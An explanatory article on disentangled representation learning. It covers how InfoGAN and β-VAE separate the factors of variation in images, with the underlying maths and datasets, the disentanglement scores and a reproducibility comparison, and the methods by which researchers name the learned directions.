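# Disentangled representations from InfoGAN and β-VAE, and how their learned factors are given meanings

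## What it means to separate the factors behind data

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to describe each item of data by a short list of numbers, so that each number tracks one property of the item. Most of the work concerns images. The pixels of a photographed face mix together the effects of head pose, lighting and expression, and the model's description should separate them. InfoGAN (2016) and β-VAE (2017) made this feasible for large image collections that have no labels for such properties. Without labels, the learned numbers have no names, so someone has to work out after training what each one means.

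A picture of one flat shape is about the simplest case. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, generated 737,280 small black-and-white images, each showing a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of six sizes and at one of 40 angles. They trained a model to compress each image into ten numbers and rebuild the image from them. The model received only the pixels. After training, the researchers plotted the ten numbers against the position, size and angle they had used to make each image. One number followed horizontal position, another vertical position, and a third size. Two followed rotation, and the other five carried almost no information about the image.

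A *factor of variation* is a property that differs between data items, such as size here. Each of the ten numbers is a *latent unit*, one coordinate of the model's internal code for an image. A *disentangled representation* is a code in which each latent unit responds to one factor of variation and hardly to the others.

Even in this toy dataset, the learned units matched the true factors only loosely in places. The two rotation units behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle, but for the square they completed a full cycle in a quarter turn, because a square looks the same after every quarter turn. Higgins and colleagues matched none of the ten units to the kind of shape, and they left discrete factors to later work. They also cautioned that agreement with human intuition was common in their runs but not guaranteed. When they switched off one term of the training objective, they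 got a dense code that mixed the factors.

### Why researchers want such codes

The goal of separating the factors behind data predates both InfoGAN and β-VAE. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described an image as the product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, which interact so closely that a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They contrasted disentangling these factors with the more familiar aim of invariance, where a model learns to ignore whatever does not matter for its task. A system that only recognises faces can ignore lighting, but one meant for several tasks cannot safely do so because a later task may depend on it. They concluded that it is more robust to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

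If one unit stands for size, a person can read an object's size directly from the code, and can resize the object in a generated image by changing that unit alone. Researchers also hope to reuse the code on new tasks. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small green apple. If separate units represent shape, colour and size, a simple classifier that relies on shape should work just as well on big apples and red ones, including combinations absent from its training.

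Reuse has the weakest support of these benefits. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and could not confirm that better-separated codes let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. Their result covers the methods and datasets of that time and does not affect the case for reading and editing.

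### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers share the intuition but have not agreed on a formal definition. The usual wording, which Higgins and colleagues used in 2017, starts from the data and considers which units change when one factor changes. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) starts from the code instead, and requires that changing one component alter the output exactly as changing the corresponding factor would.

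Researchers disagree about whether a factor should get one unit or several, as with the sine and cosine units above. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to settle the question with ideas from physics. Their example is a grid on which a single object can move left or right, move up or down, or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. Each kind of change forms a *group*, roughly a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. On their definition, a code is disentangled with respect to these three groups if it splits into three independent parts and each group affects only its own part. A part may have any number of dimensions, so two units for one angle are acceptable. The axes for position also need not line up with horizontal and vertical.

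By the same reasoning, a faithful code has to keep 3D rotation together in one part rather than use a separate unit for each of three axes. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another leaves it facing a different way than the same turns in the opposite order. Because the order matters, the group of 3D rotations does not split into three independent parts, one for each axis.

The definition does not supply the list of groups. Higgins and colleagues grant that some grid worlds also split mathematically into groups that blend colour with position, and they assume that the world has a natural split. So a code is disentangled relative to a list of factors that has to come from outside the definition. How to define disentanglement is still an open question. *L-VAE* (2025) notes that various definitions remain in use, and *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*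 (2026) even makes each latent unit a whole vector, with the code as the sum of those vectors.

Statistical independence between units is not enough to separate the factors. Higgins and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that older techniques such as principal component analysis already produce independent units, and these need not line up with the factors. Suppose one unit stores size plus brightness and another stores size minus brightness. Together they determine both properties, and if size and brightness follow independent bell curves of equal width, the two units are also independent, but a reader cannot determine either property from one unit alone.

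### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The training methods and the scores both rest on a little information theory, which a property with two outcomes is enough to illustrate. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

If half the shapes in a dataset are large and half are small, the entropy of size is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If 90% are large, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "large" is usually right.

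The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i} .$$

With $P$ as the 90/10 split and $Q$ as the even one, the KL divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.74 bits, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is zero only when the distributions are equal.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With the even split of large and small shapes, suppose a latent unit is high for 90% of the large shapes and low for 90% of the small ones. Knowing whether the unit is high or low reduces uncertainty about size from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the unit always matched the size, and 0 if the unit were unrelated to size. Mutual information also equals the KL divergence between the two variables'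 actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

### Variational autoencoders

The model in the opening experiment was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It has two neural networks trained together. The *encoder* takes an image $x$ and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent unit. The unit's value is $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The *decoder* takes the resulting code and returns a probability distribution over images, which can be used to produce a reconstruction. The *prior*, $p(z)$, is the distribution that codes should follow before anyone has seen an image. It is usually a standard normal distribution for each unit, independently.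 To make a new image, we sample a code from the prior and run the decoder on it.

Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to each real image. Calculating it would mean summing over every code that could have produced the image, which is out of reach for a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the *evidence lower bound*:

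$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the noisy code that the encoder assigns to $x$. The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild the image accurately from that code. The second is a charge for letting the code stray from the prior. For a single unit, measured with natural logarithms, the charge is

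$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A unit that returns $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image has a KL penalty of zero and conveys no information about the image. A unit that returns $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ has a penalty of 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits, and training will keep those values only if they improve the reconstruction by at least as much. In 2016, Higgins and colleagues used this penalty to tell the working units from the five idle ones, whose penalties were near zero. β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the KL penalty by a number β, normally above 1. The shape experiment used β = 4.

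Locatello and colleagues split β-VAE's KL penalty, averaged over a dataset, into two terms. The first is the mutual information between images and codes, and penalising it limits how much information the codes can hold about the images. The second is the KL divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Penalising it pushes the code's units towards independence, because the prior treats them as independent.

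### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder and no reconstruction. In the 2014 design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a *generator* $G$ turns random inputs $z$ into images, and a *discriminator* $D$ estimates the probability that a given image came from the real data. Training alternates between them on a single objective, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

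$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator and discriminator to counterfeiters and police. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the generator is optimal when it reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ for every sample. Real networks don't reach this optimum, and if training is badly balanced, the generator can map many different inputs to the same image.

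A plain GAN is poorly suited to disentangling because it has no way to recover the input that would generate an existing image, and nothing in its objective gives any single input a consistent effect on the image. InfoGAN adds a network that recovers some chosen inputs from the generated image.

### The usual test data

Research on disentanglement often uses four datasets. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), released as a "unit test" of disentanglement, contains 737,280 images of hearts, ellipses and squares, with every combination of shape, size, angle and position appearing exactly once. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) likewise includes each combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation once, in 480,000 rendered scenes. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA for predicting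 facial attributes. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes per image. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, labelled by digit but not by the slant or thickness of the stroke.

Each image in the first two datasets was generated from a list of factors, so learned factors can be checked against that list. The faces in CelebA were not generated this way. When Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAE on CelebA in 2017, changing the value of one unit turned an image of an elderly man into one of a younger woman, and they reported this as a factor the model had discovered. Someone who thinks of age and sex as separate properties would call the same unit entangled because it changes both.

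### From training to names

Researchers generally work with these models in the same order. They train a model, usually many times, because a different *seed* (the number that sets a run's random choices) can produce a differently arranged code. They then score how well each code separates the factors and keep one run based on its score. To name a latent unit in that run, they make a *traversal*, a row of outputs produced by changing that unit while holding the others fixed, and name the unit after what changes along the row, such as "size" or "rotation". This name is a guess, and it still needs to be tested on images that weren't used to make it.

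The middle of this sequence relies more on labels than the beginning does. Most scores compare the code with known factors, which an unlabelled dataset lacks, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β either with a small amount of labelled data or by looking at the pictures.

The alternative is to name the factors first. In *Improving Latent Representations via Explicit Disentanglement*, a student paper from Berkeley, Hejna, Vangipuram and Liu call a code explicit if the user knows before training which factor each part will hold, and implicit if the user can find out only afterwards. They object that searching an implicit code unit by unit becomes impractical as codes grow, and that nothing guarantees the code contains the wanted factor. Their own methods avoid the search by using weak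 supervision (training information short of a full label for every item). They acknowledge that someone must specify the factors in advance, so a concept nobody thought of is hard to learn this way. A 2017 comparison by Higgins and colleagues on rendered images of chairs illustrates this limitation. Both β-VAE and DC-IGN, an earlier network trained with some labels, separated out the viewing angle, which the labels covered. β-VAE also had units for chair width and leg style, which DC-IGN's design prevented it from learning.

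## Training a GAN whose chosen inputs can be read back from its output: InfoGAN

In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) split a GAN's random input in two so that one part would have a consistent effect on the image. Most of the input is plain noise $z$, and a few extra numbers form a code $c$ for the main factors of variation. For handwritten digits, they used one ten-way category, which they hoped would represent the digit, and two continuous numbers that might represent its slant and thickness.

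Simply feeding $c$ to the generator is not enough. The discriminator sees images without their codes, so the game only rewards a match between the overall distribution of generated images and that of real ones. A generator can achieve this match while ignoring $c$, by drawing all its variety from $z$. InfoGAN therefore subtracts a multiple of the mutual information between the code and the image from the value of the game:

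$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I\big(c;\,G(z,c)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary GAN objective and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The generator's updates lower the total, so they push up the mutual information, which is high only if the code can be worked out from the image.

### A bound that a network can compute

The mutual information depends on $P(c|x)$, the probability of each code given an image $x$, which is out of reach for a neural generator. InfoGAN approximates it with another network, $Q(c|x)$. The derivation starts from mutual information as a reduction in uncertainty:

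$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c|x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c|x)}\big[\log P(c|x)\big].$$

Next, write $\log P$ as $\log Q + \log (P/Q)$. The average of the second part over $c$ is a KL divergence, so

$$I(c;x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(c|x)}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and dropping it leaves a lower bound:

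$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;x).$$

The remaining average is over codes drawn from the unknown $P(c|x)$. Drawing a code and then generating an image from it gives pairs with the same joint distribution, so training can use the code that made each image instead. The bound is tight when $Q$ equals $P(c|x)$, because the dropped term is then zero.

For a code with ten equally likely categories, $H(c) = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. If $Q$ gives every category a probability of 0.1 for every image, the first term is $-2.30$ and the bound is 0. If $Q$ always gives the right category a probability of 0.9, the first term is $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$ and the bound is about 2.20. The mutual information then lies between 2.20 and 2.30, since it can't exceed the code's entropy.

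When Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on MNIST, the bound rose quickly to about 2.30, so the generated images carried essentially all the information in the category. They also trained an ordinary GAN with a $Q$ that did not influence the generator, and found little mutual information between code and image.

### A training step and the choices behind it

Each training step draws $z$ and $c$ at random, and the generator turns them into a batch of images. The discriminator's update uses these and a batch of real images, as in any GAN. $Q$ then receives the generated images, and the next update changes both $Q$ and the generator to raise the log-probability that $Q$ assigns to the codes used to make them. The same update also changes the generator so that the discriminator is more likely to classify its images as real. No image needs a label, because the training program drew the codes itself.

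For a categorical code, $Q$ returns a probability for each category. For a continuous code, it returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, which scores well when it is narrow and centred on the true value. In most of the experiments, $Q$ shared all its convolutional layers with the discriminator, so it added little computation to training.

The designer has to choose the number of codes, their types and distributions, and $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for categorical codes and usually made it smaller for continuous codes, whose mutual information with the image has no upper limit. On MNIST they used 62 noise variables, one ten-way code with equal probabilities, and two continuous codes distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Ten equal categories suit MNIST because it has ten digits in similar numbers, so this choice uses knowledge of the dataset even though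 training uses no labels.

In *Elastic-InfoGAN*, Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested InfoGAN on versions of MNIST in which the digits were not equally common. Some of its categories duplicated a digit and others mixed several. Letting the model learn the category probabilities did not reliably fix this, because the categories sometimes grouped digits by rotation, which is also a valid way to divide unlabelled images. The results improved when they added a loss term that makes an image's internal features similar to those of an altered copy, such as a crop, and different from those of other images. This term adds an assumption about which alterations leave an object's identity unchanged.

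The choice of training images can also affect what the codes describe. In *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) proposed training on black shapes against a white background if the codes should describe shape, since colour would then hardly vary, but they did not test this.

### Why mixed codes carry as much information

Mutual information rewards the generator for using the codes, but not for giving each code a separate effect. A generator could set a digit's slant from $(c_2+c_3)/\sqrt{2}$ and its width from $(c_2-c_3)/\sqrt{2}$, much like the units that mixed size and brightness. Both codes could still be recovered from the image, but changing $c_2$ alone would alter both slant and width.

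Any smooth, invertible mixing of the codes leaves the mutual information unchanged. The appendix of *MIM4DD* (2023) gives a short proof by change of variables. Mutual information is the average of

$$\log \frac{p(c,x)}{p(c)\,p(x)},$$

and re-expressing $c$ in new coordinates multiplies $p(c,x)$ and $p(c)$ by the same factor, which cancels. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, warned that maximising mutual information can therefore produce highly entangled codes. Any separation in InfoGAN has to come from the factorised prior, the factorised $Q$ or the networks themselves.

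The prior draws each code independently, which rules out some mixtures. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are uniform, the mixture above produces a diamond of slant–width combinations instead of a square, so no digit is extreme in both. If the real data include such digits, the discriminator can penalise their absence. A bell-curve prior does not rule out this mixture, because rotating the prior leaves it unchanged. *Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) illustrates this with a code for wall colour and floor colour. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of the problem.

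$Q$ is factorised, meaning that it predicts each code separately. If an image reveals $c_2+c_3$ precisely but $c_2-c_3$ only vaguely, the remaining uncertainty about the two codes is linked. $Q$ cannot represent that link, so the bound falls. Training therefore favours generators whose images leave independent uncertainty about each code, but this preference disappears if the images reveal every code exactly. It also depends on $Q$ learning its standard deviations, as the appendix of *InfoGAN* describes. If they are all fixed at 1, training minimises the summed squared error of the predictions, and with a bell-curve prior, rotating the codes leaves that sum unchanged.

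*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) analysed the fixed version and credited InfoGAN's reasonable results to implementation choices of this kind. When a partly trained model was switched to a $Q$ that could represent links between codes, its separation score fell to the minimum and training broke down. This shows that the unrestricted $Q$ is unstable, but it is weak evidence that factorisation kept the codes separate.

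Experiments with encoders give indirect evidence about the role of the networks. Tschannen and colleagues trained encoders on halves of MNIST digits. Because the encoders were invertible, the true mutual information stayed the same whatever they learned, yet digit classification from the codes improved during training. They also trained an invertible encoder whose codes were worse for classification than raw pixels. Codes with the same mutual information can therefore differ greatly in quality. In their tests, the choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of estimator.

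### What InfoGAN found in five image collections

On MNIST, changing the ten-way code mostly changed the digit. When Chen and colleagues matched each category to a digit and used $Q$ as a classifier, its error rate was 5%. Training used no labels, but the matching needed someone who could recognise digits. Of the two continuous codes, one changed the digit's slant and the other its width. Both still gave sensible images at values from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training.

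On rendered 3D faces, DC-IGN had learned horizontal angle, vertical angle and lighting with supervision. InfoGAN, with five continuous codes, learned all three without supervision. Another of its codes changed faces from wide to narrow, a property nobody had labelled. On chairs, a continuous code captured rotation in one set-up and width in another.

For each factor in the face and chair pictures, Chen and colleagues showed whichever of five runs looked most like the earlier supervised result. They also tuned the settings separately for most factors. For chairs, the weight on the continuous code was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The four face factors came from at least three separately configured models, so the pictures don't show that one model's code separated all four.

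The last two datasets were photographs. On Street View house numbers, one code changed the lighting and another changed the digits beside the central one. On CelebA, where the model had ten codes with ten values each, the codes shown in the paper changed head angle, glasses, hairstyle and expression. Head angle is the most striking, because no face in the dataset appears in more than one pose. Outside MNIST, the evidence consists of traversals that the researchers named by eye, without counting how often the names fit.

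### Making the effect of each code easier to tell apart

InfoGAN-CR adds a training term that targets separation more directly. The generator makes two images that share the value of one randomly chosen code $c_i$ and differ in the others. Another network, $H$, takes the pair and predicts which code they share. The generator and $H$ both train to make this prediction accurate, which favors codes with visible, distinct effects. With five codes, uniform guessing gives an average log-probability of $\ln(1/5) \approx -1.61$, and perfect prediction gives 0.

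Lin and colleagues began with easy pairs, whose unshared codes differed by at least 1.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and later removed that minimum. On dSprites, the term raised the average of a common separation score (1 is perfect) from 0.82 for a stabilised InfoGAN to 0.88, over 50 runs of each. On rendered teapots the results were mixed. Lin and colleagues used traversals to name the dSprites codes shape, rotation, scale and the two positions. The same paper introduced ModelCentrality, a way to choose among trained models without labels.

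In principle, the mixing problem can remain even with the new term. If the codes can be recovered from the images, a sufficiently powerful $H$ could learn to recognise a shared mixture of slant and width as reliably as a shared slant. The gain probably depends on real networks detecting simple visual properties more easily than mixtures. Zhu and colleagues deliberately built in a preference for simple properties, using one term that favours visually simple changes and a module that confines each code's effect to part of the image.

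### Searching generators that already exist

Retraining a large generator just to separate its inputs takes a lot of computation. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead searched existing GANs for useful directions, which are fixed combinations of internal numbers that a user can adjust together. StyleGAN, an image generator, first converts its noise $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$. They sampled a million such vectors and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. This took about two minutes on a desktop computer. Adding a multiple of one of these directions to $w$ edits the image.

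A direction found by PCA may change more than one factor. In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the second direction mixed head rotation with apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers of the generator produced a fairly pure head rotation. Härkönen and colleagues provided an interface with sliders for the directions, a choice of layers, and a way for the user to name the resulting edit. The names therefore come from a person who tries combinations of directions and layers and judges the pictures.

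Some edits stayed entangled. Making a car sportier also moved it to an open road, and a direction named "wrinkles" aged adults but had little effect on a child's face. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that GANSpace edits could be highly entangled. It got less entangled edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.

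InfoGAN's read-back idea also works on an already trained generator whose weights stay fixed. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), the generator makes one image from an input and another from a shifted copy of it, and a second network learns to recover the shift from the two images. The directions of the possible shifts are learned at the same time. People could often recognise what a learned direction changed in the images, but they still had to name it.

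### The same search in diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for this kind of image generation. They turn noise into an image in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. They lack a GAN's compact input space, so in *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the output. They generated about 5,000 images from one prompt and converted each into a vector with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. PCA on these vectors gave the main ways the images differed. For each direction, they trained a "slider", a small add-on to the diffusion model's weights that moves an image's CLIP vector in that direction.

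Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, named each slider after being shown several pairs of images of the slider's effect and asked to identify the change. In the user studies, people judged which sets of images were more diverse, useful or creative, which does not test whether the names were right. The search also depends partly on human categories, because CLIP learned from captions, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's biases carry over. They got similar diversity with DINO-v2, another image encoder.

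*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) finds directions without the outside encoder. It takes two images made from the same prompt and calculates how the internal vector for a word in the prompt would have to change to move one image towards the other. PCA or a sparse autoencoder then splits thousands of these changes into directions. On a small model of coloured shapes with known controls, the directions for squares spanned nearly the right space, with precision and recall both at 0.956. For circles, precision was 0.726. These figures measure the space as a whole, so mixing the axes inside it would not change them.

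Opinions differ on how usable SliderSpace's directions are. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) adopts them because they come with names, and rejects GANSpace's as too often entangled. In *RankT2I*, Allada and Yanardag (2026) object that the directions need labelling after discovery and that some look alike. For example, two landscape directions both seemed to add rows to a field of grass. In their alternative, a vision-language model lists possible edits, an image editor tries each one on a few pictures, and an algorithm keeps a varied set of those that work. Every edit therefore has a name from the start, but the method cannot find a change that the vision-language model did not list.

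## Training a VAE that must economise on information: β-VAE

InfoGAN's objective rewards information in the code, whereas β-VAE's objective puts a price on it. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues started from a limit. The encoder and decoder should reconstruct the images as accurately as possible while the KL divergence between the codes and the prior stays below some value $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\text{encoder, decoder}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) < \varepsilon .$$

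A Lagrange multiplier, here called β, turns a limit of this kind into a price. For each image, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \varepsilon\Big).$$

With β and $\varepsilon$ fixed, the product $\beta\varepsilon$ is a constant and has no influence on which networks are best. Dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective:

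$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

At β = 1, this objective is the ordinary VAE's evidence lower bound. An appendix to the 2017 paper interprets β as the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction improves as the limit on the KL divergence loosens. If β is 4 at the solution, a small increase in the allowed KL divergence improves the reconstruction term by four times that increase.

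In practice, researchers set β rather than the limit $\varepsilon$. The limit that a given β corresponds to depends on the dataset and the networks, so they can't calculate the best β in advance. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) describes the same trade-off in terms of data compression. The KL term is the rate, or how much information the code transmits, and the reconstruction error is the distortion. Models trained with different values of β fall at different points on one curve of distortion against rate.

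### What a latent unit costs

The encoder adds independent noise to each unit and the prior treats the units as independent, so the KL term is a sum of separate costs. Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the cost step by step. For a single unit it takes two averages over the noisy code:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(z)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(z)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

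Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula for the KL penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$.

If a unit has $\sigma = 0.1$ for every image, and its means average zero with a variance of 0.99 across the dataset, then $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1$ averages $0.99 + 0.01 - 1 = 0$, and the remaining term of the KL divergence, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.01$, is 2.30 nats. The two variances add up to 1 because the encoder can rescale a unit and the decoder can undo the rescaling, so training can settle on the scale that minimises the KL divergence. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, shows that the variance of the means plus the noise variance equals 1 at that scale. The average KL divergence is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+k)$, where $k$ is the ratio of the variance of the means to the noise variance, here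 99.

Suppose recording some factor in this code would reduce reconstruction error by 5 nats. At β = 1 the code adds only 2.3 nats to the loss, so including it lowers the total. At β = 4 the penalty rises to 9.2 nats, more than the reduction, and training will remove the code. If the factor instead reduced reconstruction error by 30 nats, encoding it would lower the total loss at either setting.

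A less precise code may still pay, though. Suppose the error left over is $5\sigma^2$ nats, which runs from almost nothing for a very precise code to 5 nats for a unit that is pure noise. Training then minimises

$$5\sigma^2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\ln\sigma^2,$$

and the minimum is at $\sigma^2 = \beta/10$. At β = 4 the best unit has $\sigma \approx 0.63$, saves 3 nats and costs 1.8. At β = 10 the best $\sigma$ is 1 and the unit carries nothing. Raising β therefore blurs the record of a factor before removing it, and the factors that save the least error go first. Ichikawa and Hukushima found a threshold of this kind in a VAE with linear networks. Beyond it the whole code collapses, however large the dataset.

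A code holding 2.3 nats can save 30 because the decoder scores each pixel separately. If an image consisted of 100 copies of one coin toss, a single bit in the code would save such a decoder 100 bits. A decoder that could represent the dependence between pixels by itself would save at most one nat for each nat in the code, so with β above 1, storing information in the code would never reduce the total loss. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, proved a result of this sort for a linear model whose decoder also learns how its errors are correlated. In that model, any β above 1 drives the information in the code to zero.

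### Active and inactive units

Because each unit adds its own penalty to the loss, training tends to use some units and leave others idle. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) calls a unit active if its noise variance is far below 1, and passive if its mean is near 0 and its noise variance is near 1 for every image. The decoder ignores passive units. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) adds mixed units, which are active for some images and passive for others. It also distinguishes the shutdown of some units from posterior collapse, in which every unit is passive and the code is useless.

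Idle units add nothing to the information penalty, so a designer can provide more units than necessary instead of fixing the number of codes in advance, as in InfoGAN. The penalty also favours compact codes. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blurry dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four units, and in places a small step in the code made the dot jump or appear twice. The β-VAE used two units, and small steps always moved the dot a little.

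Economising on information does not by itself explain why the units line up with the factors, since a unit for a blend of two factors can carry as little information as a unit for one. Burgess and colleagues suggest that some factors should be encoded more precisely than others because encoding them reduces the reconstruction error more. The encoder sets the noise separately for each unit, so it can record position more precisely than size only if the two are in different units. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, attribute part of the success of VAEs to the way training implicitly favours units whose small changes alter the image in perpendicular directions.

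### A score based on the factor that stays fixed

Higgins and colleagues wanted a number for how well a code separates known factors. In their procedure, a program picks one factor at random, say size, and generates $L$ pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size and random values for everything else. The encoder returns its means for both images, and the program averages the absolute differences, unit by unit:

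$$z_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big|\mu(x_{1,l}) - \mu(x_{2,l})\big| .$$

If one unit records only size, its entry is close to zero while the entries of the other active units are not. A linear classifier receives $z_{\text{diff}}$ and predicts which factor the pairs had in common. Its accuracy on new batches is the score. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it could not untangle a mixed code. Their 2016 version instead changed one factor and kept the rest fixed.

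On the 2D shapes, the classifier had to choose among horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation, so guessing would score 25%. β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, InfoGAN 73.5% and the plain VAE 61.58%. DC-IGN, which had partial supervision, scored 99.3%, so β-VAE matched it without labels. An untrained VAE and the raw pixels both scored about 45%.

Higgins and colleagues made two choices that raised their main reported score. Their test omitted the kind of shape, a factor that β-VAE did not separate. For each method, they also trained ten copies, scored each three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs in which training had failed. In *β-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds and kept every run.

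| Method | Original score (2017), four factors | Reproduction (2021), mean, four factors | Reproduction (2021), mean, all five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% | 89.09% | 74.53% |
| Plain VAE | 61.58% | 82.39% | 64.31% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% | 88.95% | 69.79% |
| Independent component analysis | 42.03% | 83.94% | 68.99% |

On four factors, β-VAE beat the plain VAE by 7 points in the reproduction, instead of the original 38. Its mean was level with that of principal component analysis, though its median was higher than its mean, at 95.15%, because a few bad runs pulled the mean down. Fil and colleagues got better results from a convolutional network, often close to 100% on four factors and about 90% on five. The original figure therefore describes what β-VAE can achieve in a good run, but doesn't reliably predict the result of a single run.

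The comparison with InfoGAN is less reliable. Higgins and colleagues had trouble training InfoGAN on these shapes, and its images of them were inaccurate, so its score of 73.5% might have been higher with better training.

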